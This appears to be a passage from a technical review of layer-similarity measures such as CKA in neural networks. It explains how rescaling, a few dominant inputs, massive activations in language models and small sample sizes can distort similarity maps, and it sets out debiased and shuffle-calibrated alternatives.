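CKA is the cosine of the angle between K and K + E. Any part of E proportional to K only makes the table longer, and a cosine ignores length. Call the rest E⊥. It turns the table through an angle of about ‖E⊥‖ / ‖K‖, and since turning a vector through a small angle θ lowers the cosine by about θ²/2,

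1 − CKA ≈ ½ · (‖E⊥‖ / ‖K‖)²

*Contravariance Theory* proves this expansion for cosines in general. The square in the expansion keeps the scores high. The first two terms of E are proportional to the update and the third to the update's square, so for a given stream, halving a small update cuts the loss of similarity to about a quarter. If the update goes only into unused directions, the first two terms vanish, and halving the update cuts the loss to a sixteenth.

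In the earlier example of four photographs, x records the object and y the setting. Suppose the stream holds x in one unit, and a layer adds 0.1y. If the layer adds it to that same unit, giving x + 0.1y, CKA between the layer's input and output is 0.990. If it adds 0.1y to an empty unit, CKA is 0.99995, as before. The second update lowers CKA about 200 times less than the first, but only the second lets a linear probe read the setting. In the first case, the object and setting are combined in a single number, and no linear probe can separate them.

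How much small updates add up over a run of layers depends on whether they reinforce one another. If ten layers each add 0.1 times a different, uncorrelated feature to the unit that holds x, the first and last states have a similarity score of 0.91. If all ten add 0.1y, the score falls to 0.5. So a block of high similarity across ten layers means that their combined update is small compared with what the stream already holds, or that it mostly rescales the existing pattern. We can't tell from the block whether the layers carry out one operation or several.

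This probably also explains the boundary that Raghu and colleagues produced by removing a skip connection. Without the connection, the layer replaces the stream instead of adding to it, so the change need not be small. Testing whether flat trajectories explain the segments in vision transformers requires experiments on the layers themselves.

*Contravariance Theory* proves that when CKA is near 1, one rotation and one overall rescaling bring the two sets of activations close together. But the upper bound on the remaining mismatch shrinks only with the fourth root of 1 − CKA. At a CKA of 0.99995, that fourth root is 0.08, so the bound still allows a signal about a tenth the size of the main one to appear or disappear.

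### Operations that a map hides or invents

Suppose the stream holds x and 0.1y, and the next layer deletes y. CKA gives the same score whichever of the two layers comes first, so the score is again 0.99995. But if the network's task is to report whether a photograph shows an indoor scene, which only y encodes, its accuracy falls to chance.

Now let the layer multiply y by 30 instead, from 0.1 to 3, which loses nothing. The variances go from (1, 0.01) to (1, 9), and

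CKA = (1 · 1 + 0.01 · 9) / (√(1² + 0.01²) · √(1² + 9²)) ≈ 0.12

No CKA threshold can classify both cases correctly, because any cut-off low enough to count the harmless rescaling as "no change" also counts the deletion as "no change". Procrustes has the same problem, since its angle is about 6 degrees for the deletion and 66 for the rescaling. Average canonical correlation correctly ignores the rescaling but also gives the deletion a perfect score. Regression would catch the deletion if the analyst knew to look for y, predicted the earlier layer from the later one, and scored y separately.

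Rescaling can also create a whole segment. In a 24-layer linear network that only passes x and 0.1y along, every pair of layers has a similarity score of 1. If layer 8 instead multiplies y by 30 and layer 16 divides it by 30, the output stays the same for every input. But the similarity map now shows a square over layers 8 to 15, which score 1 with one another and 0.12 with the rest of the network. These middle layers still only pass along x and a rescaled y, though a reader used to such maps might well call the three runs of layers encoding, reasoning and decoding.

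Training is unlikely to produce such a network, but the example shows that two networks can give the same output for every input and still have maps with different numbers of segments. The function a network computes from input to output therefore doesn't determine its map. There are some exact results on how much freedom of this kind a network has.

### How far function fixes geometry

*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) describes every pair of weight matrices that reaches the lowest possible training error in a network with two layers of weights and no nonlinearity. The first matrix, W₁, turns an input x into a hidden representation W₁x, and the second, W₂, turns that into the output. The pairs fall into four nested or overlapping classes, and some differ by more than an invertible map that the next layer can undo.

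| Solution type | What it minimises, besides training error | Table of input similarities |
|---|---|---|
| General linear | Nothing | Almost arbitrary |
| Least-squares | Size of the overall map W₂W₁ | Almost arbitrary |
| Minimum representation-norm | Size of the hidden activations plus size of W₂ | Unique |
| Minimum weight-norm | Size of W₁ plus size of W₂ | Unique |

Braun and colleagues illustrated "almost arbitrary" with a task in which the network learns where items belong in a hierarchy. They chose a general linear solution whose hidden representations trace the outline of an elephant, and the network still solves the task perfectly. In each of the two minimum-norm classes, solutions differ only by a rotation or reflection of the hidden representation, so they all have the same similarity table. For the hierarchy task, the minimum representation-norm table shows the hierarchy, with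 items close together in the tree scoring as similar. The minimum weight-norm table mixes the hierarchy with the statistics of the inputs.

Two networks can also share a hidden representation exactly and compute different things from it, because the output depends on W₂ as well. When Braun and colleagues moved networks at random through the set of least-squares solutions, the RSA scores between them changed unpredictably, whether or not the networks computed the same function. The scores stayed fixed between minimum-norm solutions of the same type, but a comparison across the two types gave an imperfect score even when the networks computed the same function.

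The geometry of a network's representations therefore depends on which kind of solution training finds. Solutions with the lowest possible error on a second dataset can still have arbitrary geometry. Requiring robustness to noise in the inputs selects the least-squares class, but this doesn't settle the geometry either. Requiring robustness to noise in the weights does, because the expected error then grows with the size of the hidden activations and of W₂, which minimum representation-norm solutions keep small. Training methods that favour small weights may push networks the same way. This is a decent explanation of why real networks often end up with orderly representations, but it means that the order depends on how the network learned as well as on the task.

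To check whether the linear result extends to nonlinear networks, Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden units on handwritten digits, using rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive values and set negative ones to zero. They then reshaped the hidden activations of 1,024 training images into a picture of two elephants. This kept every predicted class on the training set the same, but not the exact outputs. They also disrupted the table with changes that do preserve the output exactly, such as adding units that have no effect on later layers.

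Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, generalized these examples into theorems about nonlinear networks with one hidden layer. They considered a broad set of weight changes that leave the output identical on every possible input, and proved that these changes can only add, duplicate or rescale features in the hidden layer. The table of similarities therefore splits into an essential part, from features the function needs, and an auxiliary part, from features whose effects cancel or never reach the output. The essential features must stay, though their weights can change.

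Theiss and colleagues proved that, in ReLU networks, the range of RSA scores a single function can produce grows with layer width until it reaches limits that don't depend on the function. If none of the P test inputs is a weighted average of the others (with negative weights allowed), as is typical when there are fewer images than pixels, the same function can score arbitrarily close to 1 or to −1 against any reference table. This requires at most P(P − 1)/2 − 1 units beyond the minimum, or 4,949 for 100 images.

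As in the linear case, choosing the smallest weights removes most of the freedom. The auxiliary features disappear, and each essential feature gets a weight set by its contribution to the output. Under some further conditions on the function, the table is then unique at every sufficient width, and inferring computation from geometry would be justified. Nobody has shown that the large models with published similarity maps meet these conditions. The theorems also cover only a single hidden layer, so they don't establish how the layers of a deep network divide the computation.

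### Models with nearly the same outputs

Exact equivalence may be too permissive a setting, and ordinary trained models that agree closely on real data may have to resemble each other internally. A theorem gives some support for this idea in models that turn an input x into a vector f(x), keep a vector g(y) for each possible answer y, and give each answer a probability proportional to exp(f(x) · g(y)). Language models choose the next token this way. If two such models give exactly the same probabilities, and the vectors of one of them span the whole space, their final representations differ only by an invertible linear map.

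*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that the conclusion fails when the probabilities are only nearly the same, as measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the gap between two probability distributions that standard training reduces. In the paper's construction, the answer vectors point outward like spokes, and each input's vector lies closest to the spoke of its correct answer. A second model assigns the answers to different spokes and moves the input vectors with them. Both models pick the same answer for every input, but they rank the other answers differently. As all the spokes lengthen, the top answer's probability approaches 1 in both models and the other answers' contribution to the divergence vanishes, but the input vectors don't move.

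In a simulation, lengthening the spokes from 3 to 18 cut the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the average canonical correlation between the two sets of input vectors never rose above 0.001. Canonical correlation is unchanged by any invertible linear map, so a value this low means the two representations are about as dissimilar as they can be.

The evidence that training does this is weaker. Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers with only two dimensions in the final representation. In one run the cluster of trucks lay between automobiles and ships, and in another between automobiles and horses. The two models had nearly equal test losses (1.19 and 1.18) and an average canonical correlation of 0.55. But the divergence between them was about 1.1, which is not small. Also, with only two dimensions, the ten classes have to form a ring, so some pairs must be neighbours. In separate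 experiments on synthetic data, wider networks learned more similar representations.

A follow-up paper, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026), found that if two models' logits are close on average, their final representations must be close to linearly related. Logits are the raw scores f(x) · g(y) before the model turns them into probabilities. Comparing logits captures differences on unlikely answers, which KL divergence nearly ignores.

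A small KL divergence guarantees close logits only if every answer has a probability of at least τ, and even then the bound includes a factor of 4(log τ)²/τ. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ can be at most 1/50,000, so the factor is over 20 million and the bound is too loose to be useful in practice for a language model.

The difference matters in distillation, where a student model learns to copy a teacher's outputs. Nielsen and colleagues trained students on synthetic bird images, using teachers that also represented 33 visual attributes, such as crest colour. Students that matched the teacher's probabilities under KL divergence named the birds as well as the teacher did, but a linear classifier on their representations identified the attributes barely better than chance. Students that matched the logits kept much more of the attribute information. On a simpler synthetic task, all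 students reached 99.9 percent accuracy, but their average canonical correlation with the teacher was 0.58 after KL training and 0.999 after logit training.

These results cover only the final representation, but segments mostly concern earlier layers. Extending the results to those layers would need theorems about what the network's outputs determine about them, and Nielsen and colleagues describe that as an open problem.

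### The reply from contravariance

A network's function leaves much freedom in how it represents its inputs, yet independently built language models arrange texts in similar ways at similar depths. One possible explanation is the contravariance principle, which Cao and Yamins proposed in 2024. It holds that, for a network of fixed size, harder tasks have fewer solutions and those solutions are more alike.

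*Contravariance Theory*, by Yamins and Nayebi, gives the principle a mathematical form. It measures a task's difficulty at a given layer by the fewest nonlinear units that a network of the same design needs there to reach a given loss. The main argument relies on the bend in a ReLU's response where the unit switches on. A linear map can stretch or rotate activations but can't remove a bend. So if a linear map (plus a constant shift) relates two networks both before and after a layer of ReLUs, the bends must line up, and each unit that the task uses in one network has a counterpart in the other. By a second theorem, if such a map relates the networks at the final layer, their units match one layer earlier, and so on back through the network.

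The backward argument needs several conditions:

- The networks are minimal, with no duplicate units and no groups of units that cancel out.
- Their representations already agree at the final layer, up to a linear map and a shift.
- Their weights avoid an exceptional set, which random weights would hit with probability zero but which training might conceivably favour.
- For the approximate version, the final mismatch is small and no layer flattens a direction completely.

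The theory doesn't make raw CKA reliable, because two networks can compute the same function and still have a low CKA. In a counterexample from *Contravariance Theory*, one network has M copies of one feature and a single copy of another, uncorrelated feature, and a second network has the numbers reversed. If the outgoing weights are divided among the copies, the two networks compute the same function. Their CKA is 2M/(M² + 1), which is 0.20 for ten copies and approaches zero as M grows.

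The theory offers a corrected score, computed after removing the features the function doesn't need, counting each remaining feature once and scaling them all to a standard size. Two networks that meet the conditions then have the same core geometry and a CKA of 1. This correction deals with the elephant example fairly well, because those networks had room for structure unrelated to the task. It helps less with existing similarity maps, which use uncorrected scores. Many of these maps also come from the residual stream of a transformer, where the theory supports a linear match between networks but not a match between individual units. It is unclear how an analyst would identify the features to standardise.

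Theiss and colleagues object that networks usually get larger as their tasks get harder. If size grows as fast as difficulty, the set of solutions need not shrink, so task difficulty alone can't explain why representations converge. Yamins and Nayebi reply that a model can have far more weights than it needs and still use most of the units in each layer. They cite the lower losses that larger language models keep reaching, which suggest that the extra capacity is useful. This is reasonable, but a falling loss doesn't show that a layer has no duplicates or unread features, and uncorrected CKA is sensitive to even a modest number of them. Yamins and Nayebi propose measuring how many units a layer really needs by narrowing or pruning it, but leave this for future work.

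Even if every condition held, the theorems would match layers in one network with layers in another without dividing either network into stages. One version of the backward theorem allows the counterparts of a single layer's units to be spread across several nearby layers in the other network. Two networks could therefore compute all the same task-relevant features at different depths, with any boundaries between operations in different places.

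## How a few inputs or a small retraining can change the similarity map

A similarity map is computed from every input in the comparison, but inputs with unusually large activations affect it far more than the rest. In one well-studied case, a small share of the test images produced an entire segment of the map.

### Block structure in image networks

In 2021, Thao Nguyen, Maithra Raghu and Simon Kornblith trained ResNets of many widths and depths on small image datasets and made a CKA map of each. In the very wide and very deep networks, many consecutive hidden layers scored close to 1 with one another, forming a large bright square on the map. They named this pattern the block structure. It appeared with and without skip connections, and for both everyday photographs and microscope images of tissue.

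Whether the block appeared depended on the size of the network relative to its training data. Small networks had no block after training on all of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, but did after training on smaller datasets. The researchers raised the possibility that a network with more capacity than it needs may contain many redundant layers. If so, the block would be one long stage that does very little.

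In every layer of a block, the first principal component explained most of the variance, and all the layers shared that component. But a network with the same design, trained on the same data from different random weights, had a very different component. This is hard to reconcile with the block being a processing stage, because if the task required that step, retraining should roughly reproduce its content.

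### The images behind the block

In 2022, *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* traced the block structure to a few test images. CKA weights principal components by variance, so when each of two layers has one overwhelming component, their score is close to the squared cosine between those components' values across the inputs. The researchers therefore measured how far each test image lay along the largest component. Most values were small, but a few were orders of magnitude above the median. The researchers called the images with these extreme values dominant datapoints, and the same ones stood out throughout the block.

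The dominant images in each network also looked alike. In one 164-layer ResNet they had blue backgrounds, and in a copy trained from different random weights they had white ones. In networks trained on tissue images, they shared features such as clear pink backgrounds or large dark spots. Blocks differ between training runs because each network responds very strongly to some simple, common visual feature, and which feature depends on chance events in training.

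When Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith left out the 10 percent most dominant images and recomputed the map, the block disappeared in all three of the 164-layer ResNet training runs they examined. In one run, removing 1 percent was enough. The networks had not changed, so the block isn't a stage in how they process most images.

A small calculation shows how so few images can have this effect. Suppose that in each of two layers, the same 2 percent of the images lie 30 units away from the rest along one direction. Each layer also has 16 other features with a variance of 1, none of them shared between the layers. The variance along the shared direction is 0.02 × 0.98 × 30², or 17.6. If all the features are uncorrelated, CKA is 17.6² / (17.6² + 16), or 0.95, whereas it would be 0 without the 2 percent.

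To confirm that background colour was responsible, the researchers repeated an image's top-left pixel over the whole frame. In the network whose dominant images had blue backgrounds, solid blue produced even larger activations than the original images, while solid white produced much smaller ones. The network whose dominant images had white backgrounds showed the opposite pattern. Solid green had no strong effect on either network.

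Switching to a nonlinear version of CKA doesn't remove the dominant images' influence. The researchers replaced the dot product with either the cosine between two images' activations or a function that decreases with the distance between them. Linear CKA gave the strongest blocks, but removing the dominant images eliminated the blocks in every version. In samples of 128 images, a 38-layer ResNet ten times the usual width had 14 dominant images, and the 164-layer ResNet had only two.

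The block is a real feature of these networks, since the layers carry a very strong signal about background colour. But the shape of the map reveals little about what that signal is. In a 110-layer ResNet trained for 300 epochs (passes through the training data), the map hardly changed after epoch 20, while the representations in the block and the images that dominated them changed for much longer. So two snapshots of one network can have nearly the same map even though their blocks carry different information.

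### Training without the block

Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith also changed the training. At each step, they estimated how much of a layer's variance its first principal component explained, and added a penalty if this share exceeded 20 percent. The blocks disappeared, and accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. CIFAR-100, in the table, is a similar dataset with 100 classes.

| Training data | Network | Standard accuracy (%) | Accuracy with the penalty (%) |
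|---|---|---|---|
| 6% of CIFAR-10 | 56 layers | 77.8 | 79.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 164 layers | 94.4 | 94.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 38 layers, 10 times as wide | 95.7 | 95.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 224 layers | 74.0 | 75.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 38 layers, 10 times as wide | 80.5 | 81.1 |

Several ordinary training methods had similar effects. Shake-Shake regularization, which randomly varies how parallel branches of a network combine, eliminated the block at every network size tested. Randomly altering the colours of the training images reduced it. Starting from a network trained on other data and using smaller batches of images each reduced it too, although the largest networks still had visible blocks.

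These results show that a network can classify images well without a block, but not that the layers in the original block contributed nothing, because a network trained with the penalty may distribute its computation differently across layers. The researchers caution against attributing the better accuracy to the block's disappearance, since any change to training can have other effects. The safest conclusion is that the presence of a long segment depends on details of training that have little to do with how well the network performs its task.

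### How far a few points can lower CKA

When two layers share dominant images, CKA is too high to reflect how the other images compare. It can be too low when only one of the layers has them. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved how far the score can fall. They start with a centred representation X and make a copy of it. In the copy, one subset of points, S, stays where it is, while every other point moves the same distance c in the same direction. The next layer can ignore this shift completely if its incoming weights are perpendicular to that direction. As c grows without limit, CKA between the original and the copy approaches

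CKA → [ρ / (1 − ρ)] · [‖m‖² / E‖x‖²] · √D

- ρ is the share of the points in S. The first factor is tiny when S is small and equals 1 when S is half the data.
- m is the average position of the points in S in the original representation, so ‖m‖² is its squared distance from the centre of the data.
- E‖x‖² is the average squared distance from the centre over all the points. The second factor is therefore small when S was already centred near the middle.
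- D is the participation ratio, an estimate of how many dimensions the data effectively occupies. If λᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal component, D = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ². It equals k when k components have equal variance and the rest have none, and is close to 1 when a single component dominates.

The result does not depend on the direction or distance of the shift. Once the shift is very large, the copy's table of similarities depends almost entirely on which of the two groups each input belongs to. The limit is therefore the CKA between X and a single unit z, which equals ρ for each moved point and −(1 − ρ) for each point in S. Because the n points in X average to zero, the numerator ‖Xᵀz‖² is n²ρ²‖m‖². The denominator is n√(Σλᵢ²) multiplied by nρ(1 − ρ). Dividing the numerator by the denominator and replacing √(Σλᵢ²) with E‖x‖²/√D gives the theorem.

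The formula gives the same answer whichever of the two groups moves, so it also covers a single outlier. For example, suppose a set of 10,000 inputs has an effective dimension of 25, and one point that began at a typical distance from the centre is moved. The first factor is about 1/10,000, the second is 1 and the third is 5. CKA therefore approaches 0.0005 as the point moves farther away, even though the other 9,999 points keep exactly the same positions relative to one another.

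The outlier has to be extreme, though. If it moves in a direction that the layer doesn't otherwise use, CKA is 0.71 after a shift of about 45 times the typical distance from the centre, and reaches 0.1 at about 140 times. Davari and colleagues likewise found that a single image's activations had to move a long way before CKA became low. When a whole group of images moves together, a much smaller shift is enough to lower CKA.

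Moving a group does not always lower the score. If the data already forms two tight clusters that are far apart, and one of them moves further away, the limit is close to 1, because the shift only enlarges a pattern that already accounted for nearly all the variance. If each cluster is a single point and the two are a distance d apart, ‖m‖² is (1 − ρ)²d², the average squared distance is ρ(1 − ρ)d² and D is 1, so the three factors multiply to exactly 1.

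These two cases show how the same few inputs can produce both a segment and its edges. Layers in which the same inputs dominate have similarity scores near 1, although they may represent all the other inputs differently. If those inputs no longer dominate in the next layer, the score can drop to nearly 0, even if the representations of the other inputs haven't changed.

### Tests on artificial and real representations

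Davari and colleagues first tried this on artificial data, with 10,000 random points in each of two adjacent 1,000-dimensional cubes. As they moved one cube away from the other, linear CKA quickly fell below 0.2, although the arrangement inside each cube was unchanged and the cubes remained separate. This agrees with the theorem, which gives a limit of about 0.11 for these cubes. A nonlinear version of CKA also fell below 0.2, except at a setting that made it sensitive only to very close neighbours.

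For a more realistic test, they recorded the last hidden layer of a CIFAR-10 network for 10,000 training images. A linear classifier could sort these activations into the ten classes with about 91 percent accuracy. They then moved the activations for all the images of one class in a direction that did not cross any of the classifier's boundaries. The same classifier still sorted more than 90 percent of the images correctly, but CKA between the original and altered activations quickly fell to nearly 0.

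High scores can be equally misleading. Davari and colleagues trained one network to classify CIFAR-10 images and another to memorise random labels for the same images, and left a third untrained. The classifier's early layers had fairly high CKA with those of the other two. Yet the filters in the first two layers looked completely different, and linear probes showed that the features differed in how useful they were for recognising objects. Similar geometry in an early layer is therefore weak evidence that two networks have learned the same first step, or even that both have learned a first step at all.

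### Retraining a network towards a chosen map

In constructed examples, networks with the same outputs can have very different maps. Davari and colleagues tested how far the map of an ordinary trained network can change without a loss of accuracy. They continued training the network to reproduce its original outputs while also making its CKA map match a target they had chosen. Whenever accuracy on held-out images fell too far, the procedure put less weight on matching the target map.

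The original network classified 85.9 percent of the test images correctly. Accuracy was 85.4 percent after retraining made its first and last layers similar, 85.5 percent when all its layers were made similar, and 85.4 percent when all were made dissimilar. Networks retrained to produce similarity maps resembling a Christmas tree, a carrot and a sword scored between 85.3 and 85.7 percent. The first three retrained networks also stayed within half a percentage point of the original's average accuracy on blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted images.

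They also revisited the blocks in wide networks by training 34-layer ResNets at two, four and five times the normal width, then retraining each one to bring its map closer to that of the normal-width network. The block patterns disappeared, and accuracy changed by no more than about 0.6 percentage points. A small vision transformer was nearly as flexible. Making all its layers similar lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points. The exception was making them all dissimilar, which lowered accuracy from 88.7 to 85.2 percent. Very low similarity between neighbouring layers may be hard for a transformer to achieve because each layer adds to the residual stream.

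In the network whose layers had all become similar, Davari and colleagues found that a group of images from a single class had moved far away from all other images in the last hidden layer. The optimiser had not been set up to do this, but it apparently met its target by creating this set of dominant datapoints.

One objection is that ordinary training doesn't optimise the map, so although a carrot-shaped map proves that such a network exists, researchers will never come across one by accident. Davari and colleagues partly accept this, writing that many applications may not involve the problematic transformations and that they don't mean to cast doubt on linear CKA in general. They worry most about models whose training is unknown, such as those downloaded ready-made.

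The reply works well against the retraining experiments. They show that a network's accuracy doesn't determine its similarity map, but they don't show that an ordinary map is misleading. Davari and colleagues also checked outputs and accuracy but not what each layer does, so some of the retrained networks may really have reorganised their processing.

The reply works much less well against the block structure, because that structure appeared in ordinary networks that nobody had tried to manipulate. A routine step such as altering the colours of the training images was enough to weaken the block structure. This evidence is limited mainly by its scope, since Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith studied large networks with relatively small image datasets and left open whether dominant datapoints occur in language models.

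### Extreme tokens in language models

Language models have a few activations vastly larger than the rest, which Sun, Chen and colleagues named massive activations in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024). In LLaMA2-7B, they occur in just two units, and only on the first token and the first full stop or line break. *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, in each language model it examined, all the tokens with very large activations point in the same direction, whatever the text, the layer or their position in the sentence.

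The extreme values also appear and shrink at particular depths. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces them in Qwen3-4B to one layer, where the first token's activations suddenly grow. The residual stream then carries the large values forward. According to *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025), they appear in the shallow layers, persist through the middle layers and shrink in the final ones.

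Suppose CKA is computed with one row per token on a text with 1,000 tokens and an effective dimension of 25, and the first token grows to 1,000 times the typical size. The theorem predicts a CKA of about 0.005 between the layers just before and just after the growth. Between any two later layers in which the token stays that large and keeps its direction, it predicts a CKA of almost exactly 1, even if the layers' representations of the other 999 tokens have nothing in common. Adding more texts doesn't help, because each has its own extreme token. The map would have a short early segment, a long middle one and a short final one, with both boundaries caused by a single token per text.

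The 12-layer masked language model with a sharp boundary after layer 5 has a map of this general kind. An extreme token is one possible cause, and recomputing the map without such tokens would be an easy way to check.

*OrthoRank* (Shin, Oh and Oh, 2025) compared layers separately for an extreme token, the first in the sequence, and an ordinary one at position 50. It measured the cosine between a token's activations at different layers, after the model's own normalization step, which rescales each token. For the first token in Mistral-7B, all the layers after the second formed one group with cosines close to 1. For the first token in Llama-2-13B, the layers after the fourth formed several groups, with cosines near 1 within groups and close to 0.8 between them. For the token at position 50, neighbouring layers were similar in both models, but the differences accumulated steadily with depth.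 The same layers of a model can therefore form a clear segment for the first token and show gradual change for another.

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, provide evidence about the cause. They proved that when one token's activation is much larger than all the others combined, the representation must lie mostly along a single direction. They also measured how widely the activations spread across directions, using an entropy score that is low when a few directions dominate. In most of the models they plotted, this score dropped sharply at the same depth where the first token's activation grew.

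In Llama-3 8B, deleting the update that the first layer's feed-forward module makes to the first token kept that token within twice the size of the others. The entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02. That single update to one token had therefore caused the apparent compression of the whole representation.

On this basis, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues divide language models into three phases, with boundaries at about 20 and 85 percent of depth. The first boundary matches the one Lombardo and colleagues estimated from other models with a different measure. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues have a better argument for real phases than a map alone could give, because when the first token grows, many attention heads start to attend almost entirely to it and so move less information between the other tokens. Deleting the update eliminated this behaviour too. An extreme token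 can therefore mark a real change in what the attention modules do.

But that evidence comes from attention patterns and an intervention, and it concerns only one part of each layer. The feed-forward modules at layers 10 and 20 could still perform quite different operations while the first token stays constant. There may also be more switches than three phases allow for. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) reports tokens in DeepSeek-14B that behave normally until layer 22, then grow and align with the first token's direction, so a similarity map could show an extra boundary at that layer.

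The severity of the problem depends on the model and on which tokens the analyst records. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found activations of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but none above about 40 in Llama-3-8B. In models with large values in the middle layers, one or two components explained 50 to 90 percent of the variance there, while explaining that much took hundreds in models without them. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues, however, found extremely large activations at the first token in Llama-3 8B, so the two papers may have recorded different tokens. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) found that the first token no longer stood out in size in a version of GPT-2 without layer normalization.

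### Maps with the extreme values removed

The clearest CKA evidence comes from a comparison of two language models in *LastOPD*. Yang, Fang and colleagues (2026) wanted to train Qwen3-1.7B-Base to imitate the larger Qwen3-4B, and needed to know which layers correspond. CKA between the two models' middle layers averaged 0.98 and varied little between pairings, yet the larger model scored 82.9 percent on a mathematics benchmark and the smaller one 24.5 percent.

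The models also seemed to reach their answers differently. Yang and colleagues used a tool that reads a predicted next token from each layer. In the larger model, these predictions almost never matched the final output until 63 percent of the way through the layers, when agreement jumped. In the smaller model, agreement rose gradually from layer 12. A probe could read partial sums from the larger model's activations by layer 9, long before those sums affected the predictions.

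A few units with massive activations dominated the CKA scores, so the middle layers looked interchangeable on the similarity map when they weren't. When Yang and colleagues left these units out, the best-matching layers moved closer to the same relative depth in both models, though CKA between the last layers was only 0.38.

Other researchers now remove extreme values as a precaution. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) drops the five units with the highest variance before computing CKA. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) leaves out the first token. When an average over all tokens included it, the cosine between almost any two words was close to 1, even for random pairs.

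Averaging over a text's tokens divides the first token's contribution by the number of tokens, so that contribution is larger for short texts than for long ones. CKA's centering step would remove it only if it were the same for every text. With texts of different lengths, CKA could therefore end up mostly comparing text length.

Removing extreme values may discard something the network uses. When Yang and colleagues left the massive units out of the imitation target, the smaller model's final score on the mathematics benchmark, already poor with this method, fell from 11.3 percent to 5.6 percent. It is therefore better to publish the map both with and without the extreme tokens and units. If a boundary appears only when they are included, the next step is to find out what they do in the network.

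## Sample size, chance agreement and the choice of inputs

Even without extreme inputs, a similarity map depends on which inputs the analyst records and how many. With too few inputs, the usual CKA formula gives high scores to layers that have nothing in common. Layers can also look alike because of similarities already present among the inputs, however many are recorded.

### Why unrelated layers can score 0.80

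Suppose two layers each have d units, and every activation is an independent random number with mean 0 and variance 1. The layers are unrelated, so their score should be near 0. The numerator of CKA is a sum of d² squared dot products, one for each pair of units from different layers. Each dot product sums n random terms, one per input, that average zero, so its square averages about n, and the numerator is about nd².

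The denominator is ‖XᵀX‖ times ‖YᵀY‖. To get ‖XᵀX‖², we add up the squared dot products among the units of X. A unit's dot product with itself is about n, which gives d squares of about n² each. The remaining d² or so squares are about n each, as before. The total is about n²d + nd², or nd(n + d). The two layers have roughly the same total, so the denominator is also about nd(n + d), and

CKA ≈ nd² / (nd(n + d)) = d / (n + d)

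With 4,096 units and 1,000 inputs, two layers of pure noise have a similarity score of about 0.80. Reducing the score to 0.05 would require about 78,000 inputs.

This agreement comes from the structure of the tables of input similarities. When units far outnumber inputs, the random activations for any two inputs are nearly perpendicular. Each table then has large entries on its diagonal, where an input is compared with itself, and small ones elsewhere, so any two such tables look alike.

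The bias is different for real features, which are not white noise. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact average CKA when the inputs of one layer are paired at random with those of the other. This average is √(D_X · D_Y) / (n − 1), where D is the participation ratio, the estimate of effective dimension that also appears in the outlier theorem of Davari and colleagues. For white noise this reduces to the formula above, but trained layers usually concentrate their variance in far fewer directions than they have units. For example, two 4,096-unit layers that each have an effective dimension of 25 have a chance score of 0.025 with 1,000 inputs. The number of units can therefore be a poor guide to the bias, which can change from layer to layer even in a transformer whose layers all have the same width.

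### The debiased estimator

The standard correction removes the diagonals. Let K and L be the two layers' tables of dot products with every diagonal entry set to zero, and let kᵢ and lᵢ be the sums of their i-th rows. The corrected product of the two tables is

H(K, L) = [ Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ + (Σᵢ kᵢ)(Σᵢ lᵢ) / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2 Σᵢ kᵢlᵢ / (n − 2) ] / (n(n − 3))

The first term multiplies the tables entry by entry, and the other two do the centering. Debiased CKA is H(K, L) / √(H(K, K) · H(L, L)). Shi and colleagues prove that it averages exactly zero under random pairing. With 1,000 inputs, it typically differs from zero by only about 0.0014 and is sometimes negative.

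Kornblith and colleagues added this debiased version to an update of their original CKA paper, but researchers went on publishing results from the ordinary one. In *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) compared the two versions. They first used each to compare a random 1,024 × 1,024 matrix with others that had between 10 and 250,000 columns. Ordinary CKA rose steadily with the number of columns (an approximation they cite predicts a rise from about 0.07 to 0.71), while debiased CKA stayed at zero.

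Murphy and colleagues then compared two image networks with human brain recordings. The functional MRI data covered 720 images, and the magnetoencephalography (MEG) data, which record the brain's magnetic fields, covered 1,854. Ordinary CKA with the brain data increased with depth in both networks. It also increased when they shuffled the brain responses, so that each image's activations were paired with the response to a different image. The correct pairing scored only slightly higher than the shuffled one for MRI, and no higher for MEG.

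So an apparent trend with depth remained even after shuffling broke the link between the network and brain data. Debiased CKA was near zero for the shuffled data and for MEG, and small but positive for correctly paired MRI. Only the debiased scores showed early visual areas matching early layers better and later areas matching later layers better.

### Calibrating a score against shuffled inputs

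Debiasing applies to one measure. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose a calibration that works with any similarity score that has a known maximum. For two layers and a maximum of 1, the steps are:

1. Compute the score s with the inputs correctly paired.
2. Shuffle the rows of one layer's matrix, which breaks the pairing but leaves the layer's own geometry intact, and recompute the score. Repeat this at least 200 times.
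3. Pool the real score with the shuffled ones and find the threshold τ that marks off the top 5 percent. With 200 shuffles, τ is the 191st of the 201 scores in ascending order.
4. Report (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ.

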